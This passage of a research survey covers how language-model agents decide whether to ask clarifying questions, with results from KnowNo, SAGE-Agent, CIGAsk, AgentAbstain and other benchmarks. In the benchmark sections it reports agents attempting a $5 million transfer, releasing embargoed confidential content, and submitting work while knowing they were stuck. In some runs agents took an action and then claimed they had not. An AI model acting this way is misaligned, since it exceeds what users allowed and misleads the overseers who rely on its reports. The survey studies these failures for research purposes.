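KnowNo's question lists the options that remain. When the list is longer, a system may do better to ask about a property that several plans share. Tellex, Thaker, Deits and colleagues, in *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (2012), proposed choosing such questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from the answer. Their robot took commands in ordinary language and kept probabilities for what each phrase referred to, such as which of several boxes a person meant by "the box". It asked the question with the highest information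 gain, then combined the answer with the original command. In later tests, the robot understood commands more accurately than earlier systems and needed fewer questions than when it chose them in other ways. It always asked immediately after the command, so information gain determined only which question it asked.

Uncertainty here means entropy, which researchers usually measure in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For plans with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

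H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose an agent has four plans for the shared folder:

| Plan | Probability |
|---|---|
| Erase the reports that are more than a year old | 0.4 |
| Archive the reports that are more than a year old | 0.3 |
| Archive the reports that have a newer version | 0.2 |
| Erase the reports that have a newer version | 0.1 |

The entropy is 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33 = 1.85 bits, allowing for rounding. The agent could ask whether to erase the files or archive them, and each answer has a probability of 0.5. If the user says "erase", the two remaining plans have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the user says "archive", the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.85 bits, so the question reduces the entropy by exactly one bit, the most any yes/no question can.

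| Question | Information gain | Chance of picking the right plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% |
| Erase or archive? | 1.00 bit | 70% |
| By age or by version? | 0.88 bits | 60% |
| Is it exactly the last plan? | 0.47 bits | 50% |

In this example, the questions that yield more information also do more to help the agent pick the right plan. This would not hold if the agent couldn't erase anything on the server and the same 12 reports fit both meanings of "old". The agent would then archive those 12 reports whatever the user answered, so "Erase or archive?" would still yield one bit of information but have a value of information of zero.

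### Sampling what the user might mean

The calculation needs a list of plans, which language models commonly generate. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, an early example from 2023, had a model write several clarified versions of an ambiguous input and answer each one. If the answers differ between versions, the input was ambiguous. If they vary even for a single version, the model is unsure for some other reason, such as a gap in its knowledge, and asking the user for clarification may not help.

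*Active Task Disambiguation* (2025) has the model write possible solutions and clarifying questions, then picks the question with the highest information gain over those solutions. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* and found that even a version designed to use less computation needed about 40 model calls per task.

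Samples from a single model may also all miss the same option. When Ren and colleagues ran one model with 20 different sets of examples, it sometimes never chose the right option, even though that option was on the list. *CLAIM* (2026) instead measures how much the answers of several models differ in meaning. That should help when one model overlooks a reading that another finds, but not when all of them make the same assumption.

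The agent in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* reports its own uncertainty with every action, so it needs no samples. This works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's word probabilities, but only if the reported uncertainty is accurate.

### Measuring information gain without a list

If someone has recorded what the user really wants, a program can measure a question's information gain without listing alternatives. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, from June 2026, does this during training. A model calculates the probability of each word or part of a word in the written goal before a question and again after its answer. The reward is the average rise in the logarithm of these probabilities. By about 200 training steps the average reward was around 0.15, so each word or part of a word had become about 16% more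 probable on average.

The researchers trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent that handled shop orders and flight bookings. They trained it only on shop tasks, then tested it on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agents received vague requests, and a simulated user answered the questions. The table shows success rates averaged over the two kinds of task.

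| Agent | No questions | Questions from a larger, untrained model | Questions from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Average | 23.6% | 23.0% | 27.3% |

The trained model helped every agent and added only 0.3 steps per task on average, while the untrained one made four of the five agents slightly worse. In another test, as the researchers raised the maximum number of questions, success rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

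The gains are small, partly because vague requests weren't the agents' main problem. Even when given the complete request, the Qwen3-8B agent succeeded only 18% of the time. There were 50 airline tasks, so a gain of six percentage points is three more successes.

Once trained, the model writes questions without calculating probabilities for possible goals, so it doesn't need a list of them. But a designer can't inspect which goals it considered. Training also rewards a question even if the agent would have taken the right action without the answer.

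### Uncertainty over the inputs of a tool

Suri and colleagues built an agent called SAGE-Agent around the inputs and values that a tool's definition lists. A language model proposes several tool calls and marks any input it can't determine as unknown. Each call then gets a certainty score, which is the product of one number per input:

- 1 if the model has filled in the input
- 1 divided by the number of possible values if the input is unknown and has a fixed set of values
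- 0.0001 if the input is unknown and could be anything.

Suppose the deletion tool needs a set of files and a choice between the trash and permanent erasure. A call that specifies 30 files but not the choice has a certainty of 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. If the user chooses the trash, the certainty rises to 1.

To compare questions, the agent groups the candidate calls by the answer to each question that they match. A question's score is the sum of the highest certainty in each group, minus the highest certainty overall. With the four plans for the shared folder, "Erase or archive?" would score 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3, which is also how much the question raises the chance of picking the right plan. The agent then subtracts a penalty of 0.5 for each time it has already asked about the same input. In a test of 70 requests of each kind, this penalty cut the number of questions by 18% on ambiguous requests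 and barely changed accuracy.

Suri and colleagues tested the agent on requests about documents, vehicle controls, shares, travel and files, using a language model to simulate the user. The results below are for ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o as the underlying model.

| Method | Tool calls that were fully correct | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |
| An agent prompted with the tool definitions | 55.7% | 2.56 |
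| An agent prompted to look for ambiguity before acting | 54.3% | 2.07 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| An agent with a tool for asking questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |

SAGE-Agent was only four percentage points more accurate than the next best method, but it asked only slightly more than half as many questions. When the request left nothing out, it still asked 1.08 questions per task, while the other methods asked between 2.10 and 2.94.

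The ambiguous requests in this test suit the method because each leaves the value of some input unclear. For the document tasks, the researchers took successful tool calls, hid up to three of the inputs and had GPT-4o rewrite the request without them. For the other tasks, they used requests with ambiguous inputs from an existing benchmark. With a request like "delete the old reports", however, the model can always fill in some set of files, and the scoring rule counts a filled input as certain even if the model guessed it. If the agent proposes only one call, with the wrong 30 files and "erase permanently" as inputs, the call's certainty is 1 and the agent runs it without asking.

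The score also gives equal weight to all wrong calls, whether they permanently erase data or misfile a document. A designer could add separate penalties for the tools that can do the most harm.

### Whether a generated list replaces the designer's

These methods give an agent much of what the older planners needed to choose among options, even though nobody wrote the options down in advance. Once the agent has a list, it can keep a probability for each option, work out which question best separates them and judge whether an answer would change its action. Like the telephone systems' summary actions, KnowNo's threshold can apply to requests with completely different options, because it uses only the options' scores.

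It is easier to tell whether a list of options is complete when the list is fixed in advance. A designer can inspect the ticket line's schema before the first call and later count how many callers wanted something it didn't cover. Nobody checks the list that a model writes in the middle of a task. Each list may have different gaps, so a designer can learn little about the next list from testing one.

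A missing option distorts the probabilities of the options on the list. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user means age, a 20% chance of version and a 30% chance of reports from before an office move. If the model lists only age and version, and the program rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, age gets 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. The agent then looks more certain than it should, and may act without asking.

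Asking doesn't always reveal that the right option is missing, either. A user who means the office move but is offered only age and version may pick age because it seems closer. The agent will then be even more confident in a wrong reading, much as the CMU Communicator was when its caller gave in and chose one of two cities called Athens.

### How often the right option is missing

KnowNo includes a "not listed" option for cases where the right plan is missing, but the model that failed to generate that plan also has to detect that it is missing. Calibration gives only limited protection. Suppose the right plan is missing in 40 of the 400 calibration cases, and the model gives "not listed" a score of almost zero each time. The threshold is the 60th lowest score, so those 40 cases fit within the 15% error allowance and hardly affect the threshold. The robot will then have no correct plan to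 choose from in about one new case in ten. If a wrong plan is the only option that reaches the threshold, the robot will carry it out without asking.

If the right plan is missing in 80 of the 400 cases, the 60th lowest score is almost zero. Nearly every option then reaches the threshold, so the robot asks almost every time. The guarantee holds in both situations, but a user would notice the problem only in the second.

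The available evidence on how often this happens is indirect, but the sample prompt in Ren and colleagues' paper shows how easily it can. The prompt describes a counter with a top drawer and a middle drawer, and a person who wants a Coke put in "the drawer". The options include the top drawer and the bottom drawer, but not the middle one. A person would probably guess that "bottom" meant the lower of the two, but software that looks for a drawer by name might not.

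Mullen and Manocha found that GPT-4-Turbo often responded to the prompt for options by asking for clarification instead of listing any, which limited how often the robot could succeed at any threshold they chose. In tests by Suri and colleagues, about 40% of SAGE-Agent's tool calls on ambiguous requests were still wrong in some way after it asked its questions. Missing candidates may have caused some of those failures, but others could have come from a poor choice among the candidates or a misread answer. None of these results shows how often options were missing.

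When a team calibrates an agent as KnowNo does, someone marks the right option in every case. The team can therefore measure this rate for its own requests by counting how often the right option was "not listed", and can check how high the model scored "not listed" in those cases. If the scores are low, the team could have the agent show its interpretation before any deletion, even when only one option remains. It could also let users answer every question in their own words, so that someone who means "before the office move" doesn't have to choose between age and version.

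## Whether language model agents ask when they should

In planners such as KnowNo, a program around the model compares scores and decides when to ask. Most agents have no such program, so the model has to decide. Given the instruction "delete the old reports", it has to recognise that "old" has several meanings, judge whether the difference matters and, if it does, ask before deleting anything. The difference doesn't matter if every meaning covers the same 12 files. Experiments from 2026 show that a model can manage one of these steps and still fail at the next.

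### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions from an existing collection. Annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Each model first answered the questions, and another model checked the responses for clarifying questions. In a separate test, each model read a definition of ambiguity and judged whether each question was ambiguous.

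| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

No model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. When the models were also given relevant Wikipedia passages, the rate fell or stayed the same for every model. Similarly, an agent that has just read the files in a folder may have so much material to work from that the request seems unambiguous.

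The models probably recognised ambiguity less well than the first column suggests. GPT-4o also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, so part of its 80.3% comes from a tendency to say "ambiguous" whatever the question. The difference between the first two columns is a fairer measure, and it is only 18 percentage points for GPT-4o and 24 for Claude Sonnet.

The low rate of asking is also less alarming than it looks, because the researchers had told the models to answer and a wrong answer about a film does little harm. Most of the models are old. The newest OpenAI model was GPT-4.1, and the paper gives the version of the Claude models as 3.5 in one place and 4.5 in another.

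### Deciding whether the doubt matters

A mistake does more harm when the model has tools. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on the 263 pairs of tasks in AgentAbstain. In each pair, the model should carry out one task but not the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing input or two files that contradict each other. A model passes the pair only if it completes the first task and either refuses the second or asks about it, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

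| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Within most models, success on the ordinary task in a pair went with a slightly lower chance of correctly holding back on the other task. Success depended more on the kind of problem. On average, models got 61% of pairs right when a tool was missing or broken, but only 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory.

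The models also showed no sign of following Horvitz's rule that an agent should become more cautious as the harm from a wrong action grows. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of the tasks that required only a report. In one task, three of the models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

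When an agent could discover the problem only by using its tools, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model overlooked the information or noticed it and carried on, but individual cases sometimes do. In one case, GPT-5.4 repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content anyway.

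Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found that different models fail at different steps. They gave agents software and database tasks with missing information and a tool for asking a simulated person about it. The GPT models they tested seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45% of the failures classed as task-alignment problems, its reasoning stated that it was stuck and it submitted its work anyway. A reminder to look for gaps might help models that miss them, but a model that already detects them needs something that makes it stop before submitting.

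In 17.8% of the AgentAbstain runs where a model should have held back, it avoided the harmful action but neither refused nor asked. A user would see that the work had stopped but not know why. In another 2.6%, the model took the action and then claimed that it had not.

### How much asking improves the work

A question is useful only if the answer leads to better work. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 100 programming tasks based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who knew all the requirements. It then had to build the software without further contact. The agent succeeded at a task only if its software passed every test.

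Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. A model succeeded on a task if it passed at least once in three tries.

| Task | Model | Could not ask | Could ask | Had all the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork jobs | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Upwork jobs | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Database queries | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 39.3% | 90.7% |
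| Database queries | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near zero | 5.3% | 86.0% |
| Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 9.4% | 69.1% |

Asking greatly improved results on the Upwork jobs, though neither model did as well as when it had the full requirements from the start. The instructions for those jobs told the agent to clarify important details. The other tests let the model decide whether to ask, which may be one reason it recovered less of the lost performance.

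The database and software tasks also required an agent to fill every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of filling each of four gaps, it fills all four only 41% of the time. An agent can therefore have a low success rate even if it asks most of the right questions.

The freelance agents tended to stop asking too early. Although they could ask unlimited questions, the nine models tested had, on average, obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they ended the conversation. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, failed 33 of the 100 jobs. The models also sometimes misunderstood what the client told them. When the researchers later quizzed them on requirements that the client had fully explained, 2.8% to 6.4% of the answers were wrong.

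Agents did worse when they could keep questioning the client while they wrote the code. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the newer requirements. Laban and colleagues had seen the same confusion in models that received a request in pieces.

Asking everything at the outset would miss many gaps that become visible only once an agent has looked around. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written task. This is compatible with the result from the freelance tasks, because the freelance agents could inspect the client's files before they asked anything and only had to finish asking before they started to build.

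Some gaps in a request don't stop an agent from finishing the task, so nothing prompts it to ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. They varied whether the request left the goal, the context or the constraints unclear. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73 points. Part of that fall occurred because half of these requests left out the relevant rule, so an agent could follow it only by luck or by asking.

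Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. The researchers estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete request. By this estimate, answers would mainly help agents finish incomplete work and would prevent few rule violations. The estimate is generous because it assumes that an agent gets all the missing information by asking one question.

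Huang and colleagues also found that the rate of asking depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. A model's rate of asking therefore means little without the name of the harness.

### Separate scores for two kinds of doubt

An agent may be unsure because the request is unclear or because the task is hard, and a single confidence score doesn't show which. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Gregory Matsnev has the agent report two scores at every step, using only instructions in the prompt.

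The first score, request uncertainty, is 0 if the request settles every detail, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent gives this score and a written explanation before it chooses an action. The second score is its confidence that the chosen action will bring it closer to finishing. If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. In the example of the old reports, an agent might be 95% confident that its command will delete the 30 files it has picked and still put request uncertainty at 0.5, because it doesn't know whether those are the right files.

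Matsnev tested the method on simulated shopping and household tasks, about 100 of each per model. Half of the requests lacked a detail, such as the colour of a product or the place to put an object. When the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the complete one. The table gives the share of tasks on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask.

| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
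|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 44% | 55% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 24% | 56% | 75% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 72% | 59% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 24% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17% | 21% | 51% | 72% |

Using two scores did better than using one in nine of the ten comparisons, but it averaged only 49% on shopping, where tossing a coin would give 50%. Matsnev's main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that the agent caught. The two-score method averaged 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. An agent that asked about every request would score 0.67 on both, because half of its questions would be needed and it would catch every incomplete request.

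The models failed to ask when they needed to and asked when they didn't. On shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete requests. GPT-OSS-120B asked much more often, but about three quarters of its questions concerned requests that were already complete.

The threshold needs separate tuning for each model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, GPT-5.1 caught only 4% of the incomplete requests, down from 48%. DeepSeek asked fewer needless questions at the higher setting and caught no fewer incomplete requests.

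The extra instructions may also distract an agent. Where agents failed with two scores but succeeded with one, Matsnev found that the failed runs contained long discussions of whether the request was complete, followed by little thought about the action. DeepSeek's success rate on household tasks fell from 54% to 23%. Across all models and tests, the average success rate fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be chance.

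### Rewarding a question for what the reply adds

The other remedy is to train the model. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, by Li, Wu and Meng, presents CIGAsk, a method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. One part of the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, and two others concern the model's questions.

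The first of these measures what the user's reply contributed. A fixed copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply blanked out:

reward for a question = 0.3 × [log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)]

Suppose the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6. The difference in logarithms is log 3, or about 1.10, and the question scores 0.33. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged gives a score of 0. The researchers limit the difference to between −0.5 and 2 so that a single reply can't outweigh everything else.

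In one example, a user asks about a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table of accounts has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", and when the user repeated the question, it gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and answered correctly.

This reward can't teach a model to ask if the model never tries asking, so the last part depends on whether the model asks. The model gains 0.3 for asking about a query that the dataset labels as ambiguous and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query and gets no bonus for answering one directly.

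The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

| Training | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards for asking | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
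| Without the reward for what the reply adds | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward for deciding correctly | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Telling an untrained model to ask first works much less well. It scored 0.177 when it always asked a question first and 0.312 when it always answered directly. When it could choose whether to ask, it did so more often for clear queries (about 41%) than for ambiguous ones (33%).

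Training didn't eliminate needless questions. Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in the first row, out of every 100 queries, the model would ask for clarification on 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. This is partly because of the bonus. Asking instead of answering raises the bonus by 0.6 on an ambiguous query and lowers it by 0.3 on a clear one, so asking gives a higher bonus on average whenever the chance of ambiguity exceeds one third.

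The same training led to less needless asking in Gemma-2-9B, another small model, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of the clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774. The researchers ran each training only once, so some of the difference between the models may be due to chance.

Some questions failed for other reasons, such as the model answering its own question without waiting, or restating the query without asking anything. These failures were about twice as common without the reward for deciding correctly. When the model being trained calculated the probabilities in place of the fixed copy, the answer score fell to 0.607, probably because the standard for judging questions shifted as the model changed.

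CIGAsk needs a dataset with a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every query, which nobody has for a request to tidy a shared folder. Trinh and colleagues avoid ambiguity labels, but they need a list of the missing facts for each task. In their training, a model receives 0.3 for a question about a listed fact and loses 0.1 for any other question. It also receives a final reward based on the share of listed facts it found. Even without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward if the chance that it concerns a listed fact is more than one in four. After training on 120 tasks, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and completed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

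*Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to account for how much a missing detail matters, which neither reward for asking does. It uses 700 underspecified software tasks to estimate how strongly each kind of information is associated with success, then trains a model with rewards for asking answerable questions about the kinds that matter.

### Simulated users, old and new

In both sets of training experiments, a language model played the user. POMDP researchers also relied on simulated users. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues described an influential design in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007). The simulated user drew a goal from the service's schema, such as a bar in the centre of town, and some details to find out, such as the phone number. It kept a stack of things it still had to say and took its next remark from the top. When the system asked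 a question or misunderstood, the simulated user put a response on top of the stack. A separate error model then garbled some remarks, as a speech recognizer would.

Reinforcement learning favours whatever works on the simulated user, even if it works only because the simulation is unrealistic. If simulated callers never hang up, a policy can confirm every detail three times and lose only the small penalty for each turn, while real callers would have left. A policy is also never trained on someone who says "neither", as the CMU Communicator's caller did, if simulated callers always answer the question they hear. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues showed in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005) that a policy trained with a poor user model could do well when tested on the same model and fail with a more sophisticated one.

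Language models make more flexible simulated users because they can understand a question in any wording and nobody has to write a schema of possible goals. But their behavior is still scripted. For CIGAsk, GPT-4o received the user's true intention and instructions to reply in under 20 words, to answer only what the model had asked, and to push back if a question was vague. Training against this user teaches a model to ask narrow questions about one detail at a time. A real person might respond to "Could you tell me more?" by explaining everything at once, so the training may discourage questions that would work well with real people.

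Simulated users can also misstate the intention they were given. Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with smaller models and checked eight ambiguous cases by hand. Qwen2.5-7B's replies matched the user's intention in all eight, but Qwen2.5-3B's did so in only one. When asked which period it meant, for instance, Qwen2.5-3B answered the 2019 fiscal year, although its instructions specified the first to the second quarter. With Qwen2.5-3B as the simulated user, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. The trained model also asked for clarification on only 46% of ambiguous queries, down from 87%, because sensible questions had earned little reward when the replies were wrong.

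Stronger models make such mistakes too. In the Upwork tests, a second model reviewed each of the simulated client's replies before the agent saw it. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision, and about 300 of those contained an error. The review corrected most of the errors but introduced 16 new ones. Many experiments with simulated users have no such review.

A model in training can therefore adapt to the peculiarities of a language model that plays the user, which is also the main weakness of the older programs. How much this matters in practice is unknown. Neither Li, Wu and Meng nor Trinh and colleagues report testing their trained models with people. Training with one simulated user and testing with a different one would be an easy first check.

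In both the old and new simulations, every simulated user has a settled intention from the start, and most will answer any number of relevant questions without losing patience. A model trained on them gets no practice with someone who hasn't decided which reports to keep.

### What developers report about agents in use

Data from deployed agents involve real users, but nobody has labelled which requests were ambiguous. In early 2026, Anthropic published figures on its coding agent, Claude Code. One analysis covered 500,000 interactive sessions, according to captions reproduced by MarketNews. As goals became more complex, Claude asked for clarification more often and people interrupted it more often, but the questions increased faster. Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

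These rates are well above those that Su and Cardie found for factual questions, but the two measure different things. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in only 13%. An agent that offers a choice between approaches may be unsure what the user wants, or it may be handing over a decision that the user would have been happy to leave to it.

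People's interruptions hint at what the agent failed to ask. In 32% of interruptions, people provided missing technical context. The agent may have been able to get some of this by asking, but in other cases the user may have thought of the information only after seeing the agent's work.

A drop in interruptions doesn't clearly show that an agent has become better at asking. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less help, or people may have become more willing to let it work. Among users in general, experienced ones interrupted more often than newcomers, which suggests that how often people interrupt depends on their habits as well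 as on the agent's mistakes.

Counts of questions and interruptions also leave out any obstacle that an agent never mentions. If an agent can't open three of the old reports and says only that it has finished, the user has no reason to supply a password or tell it to leave those files alone.

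## How much of the older work reached language model research

Some of what researchers found about language model agents in 2026 resembles what dialogue researchers had found 20 years earlier. The later researchers may have built on the older work, or they may have run into the same problems without knowing about it. The difference matters because a conclusion is better supported when two groups reach it independently than when one group takes it from the other.

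### From dialogue managers to language model agents

A POMDP dialogue manager decided when to ask by combining a belief state with a penalty the designer set for each question. Later systems dropped the belief state and the penalty at different times.

The first neural dialogue systems kept the belief state. In *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (2017), Wen, Vandyke and colleagues built a restaurant guide from neural networks that still held a probability for each value of each slot, such as each kind of food. Two of the colleagues, Young and Gašić, had co-written the 2013 review of POMDP systems. The networks learned by imitating written conversations between people. A system trained this way asks a question where a person would have asked one, so nobody has to set a penalty for asking. Researchers who used reinforcement learning kept the penalty. For example,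 *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems* (2017) describes a film-ticket service that lost a point for every turn.

Researchers next dropped the probabilities. In *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020), Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues trained one language model to write down the slots and values the user had asked for and then reply. They called this list a belief state, but it held a single guess for each slot, as in the telephone systems that POMDP researchers had set out to replace. The conversations were typed, so there was no speech recognizer to mishear people, which had been the main reason for keeping probabilities.

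In robotics, researchers began to publish collections of conversations in which one person guides another who controls a robot, usually a simulated one. Ren and colleagues cite four such works, dated 2020 to 2022, as the human-robot dialogue research that KnowNo builds on. In one of them, *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, a person moves through a simulated house and can ask questions of a partner who knows the route. These collections record what people asked and when, but not how unsure they were or how much effort the answer was worth.

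KnowNo keeps some of the older mathematics. Ren and colleagues describe the robot's surroundings as a POMDP and assume that the instruction only partly reveals the person's goal. However, the robot carries no belief state from one step to the next, because it writes and scores a new set of options each time. It also doesn't measure the burden of answering a question. Instead, the user chooses an acceptable error rate, so the robot asks just as often when the user is in a meeting as when the user is standing beside it.

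CIGAsk, the training method Li and colleagues developed in 2026, sets up clarification in almost the same way as Roy, Pineau and Thrun did in 2000. The hidden state is what the user wants, and at each turn the model can think, ask or answer. But the model works from the conversation so far and keeps no explicit belief about the user's intent. It loses reward for asking about a clear query. For one dataset, the researchers also subtracted 0.03 per turn while preparing the model, to keep long conversations stable rather than to save the user effort.

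*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses the belief update from the older work, but only to score questions during training. The researchers explain that they didn't calculate the expected information gain directly because they would have had to consider every possible goal and reply. POMDP researchers had faced the same problem and grouped goals into partitions. The 2026 method instead measures how much each reply raises the probability of the one goal known to be correct.

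One of the paper's examples shows how this reward treats useful and pointless questions. A customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers. Asking how they want to pay scores 0.65, because the reply reveals a gift card number that the agent needs. Asking them to confirm the exchange they just requested scores −0.05, because the extra text makes the model assign a slightly lower probability to the true goal. Staying silent scores 0. The reward therefore discourages pointless questions, but a useful question scores the same whether the customer is free or busy. The researchers say in their closing discussion that an agent should judge whether the expected benefit of asking outweighs the burden on the user, a comparison Horvitz had written out in 1999.

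The agent in Matsnev's *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* comes closer to keeping a running belief. It writes each uncertainty score into its history and can read it at later steps. But no rule connects one score to the next, so the agent could report 0.5 and then 0 without having learned anything in between.

### What six reference lists contain

Reference lists roughly show what researchers drew on. The table covers KnowNo and five papers from 2026 about whether language models ask or hold back when they should. The third column counts cited works on POMDP dialogue managers, conversational grounding and mixed-initiative interaction, and the earlier experiments on robots that ask people questions.

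| Paper | References | From the older traditions | More than ten years old | Subjects of those over ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues (KnowNo) | 65 | 0 | 3 | Conformal prediction, a language test |
| Li and colleagues (CIGAsk) | 42 | 0 | 1 | Choosing informative data |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* | 43 | 2 | 3 | Experimental design, conversation |
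| *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* | 47 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Su and Cardie | 27 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Liu and colleagues (AgentAbstain) | First 57 | 0 | 2 | Agreement between raters |

Two of the 216 entries from 2026 belong to the older traditions, and both are about conversation: Clark's 1996 book *Using Language* and a 2003 paper by Traum and Larsson on dialogue management. The paper could be counted under dialogue management instead, although it isn't about POMDPs. No entry is about POMDP dialogue managers, mixed-initiative interaction or the earlier robot experiments. A looser definition would add to KnowNo's list a 2017 paper on robots that learn people's preferences by asking them questions, which Ren and colleagues mention as a direction for future work.

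Even the two citations are weak evidence of influence. The information-gain paper cites Clark, Traum and Larsson, and two papers from 2024 in a sentence about why clarification matters. Its training method would be the same without the two older citations.

These researchers do cite older work on statistics. Liu and colleagues cite a 1990 paper on measuring agreement between raters, and Li and colleagues cite a 1992 paper on choosing which data to collect. But their histories of clarification start much later. Li and colleagues' account of question-asking methods that predate language model agents begins in 2018, and Su and Cardie describe work from 2020 as "early work" on ambiguous questions.

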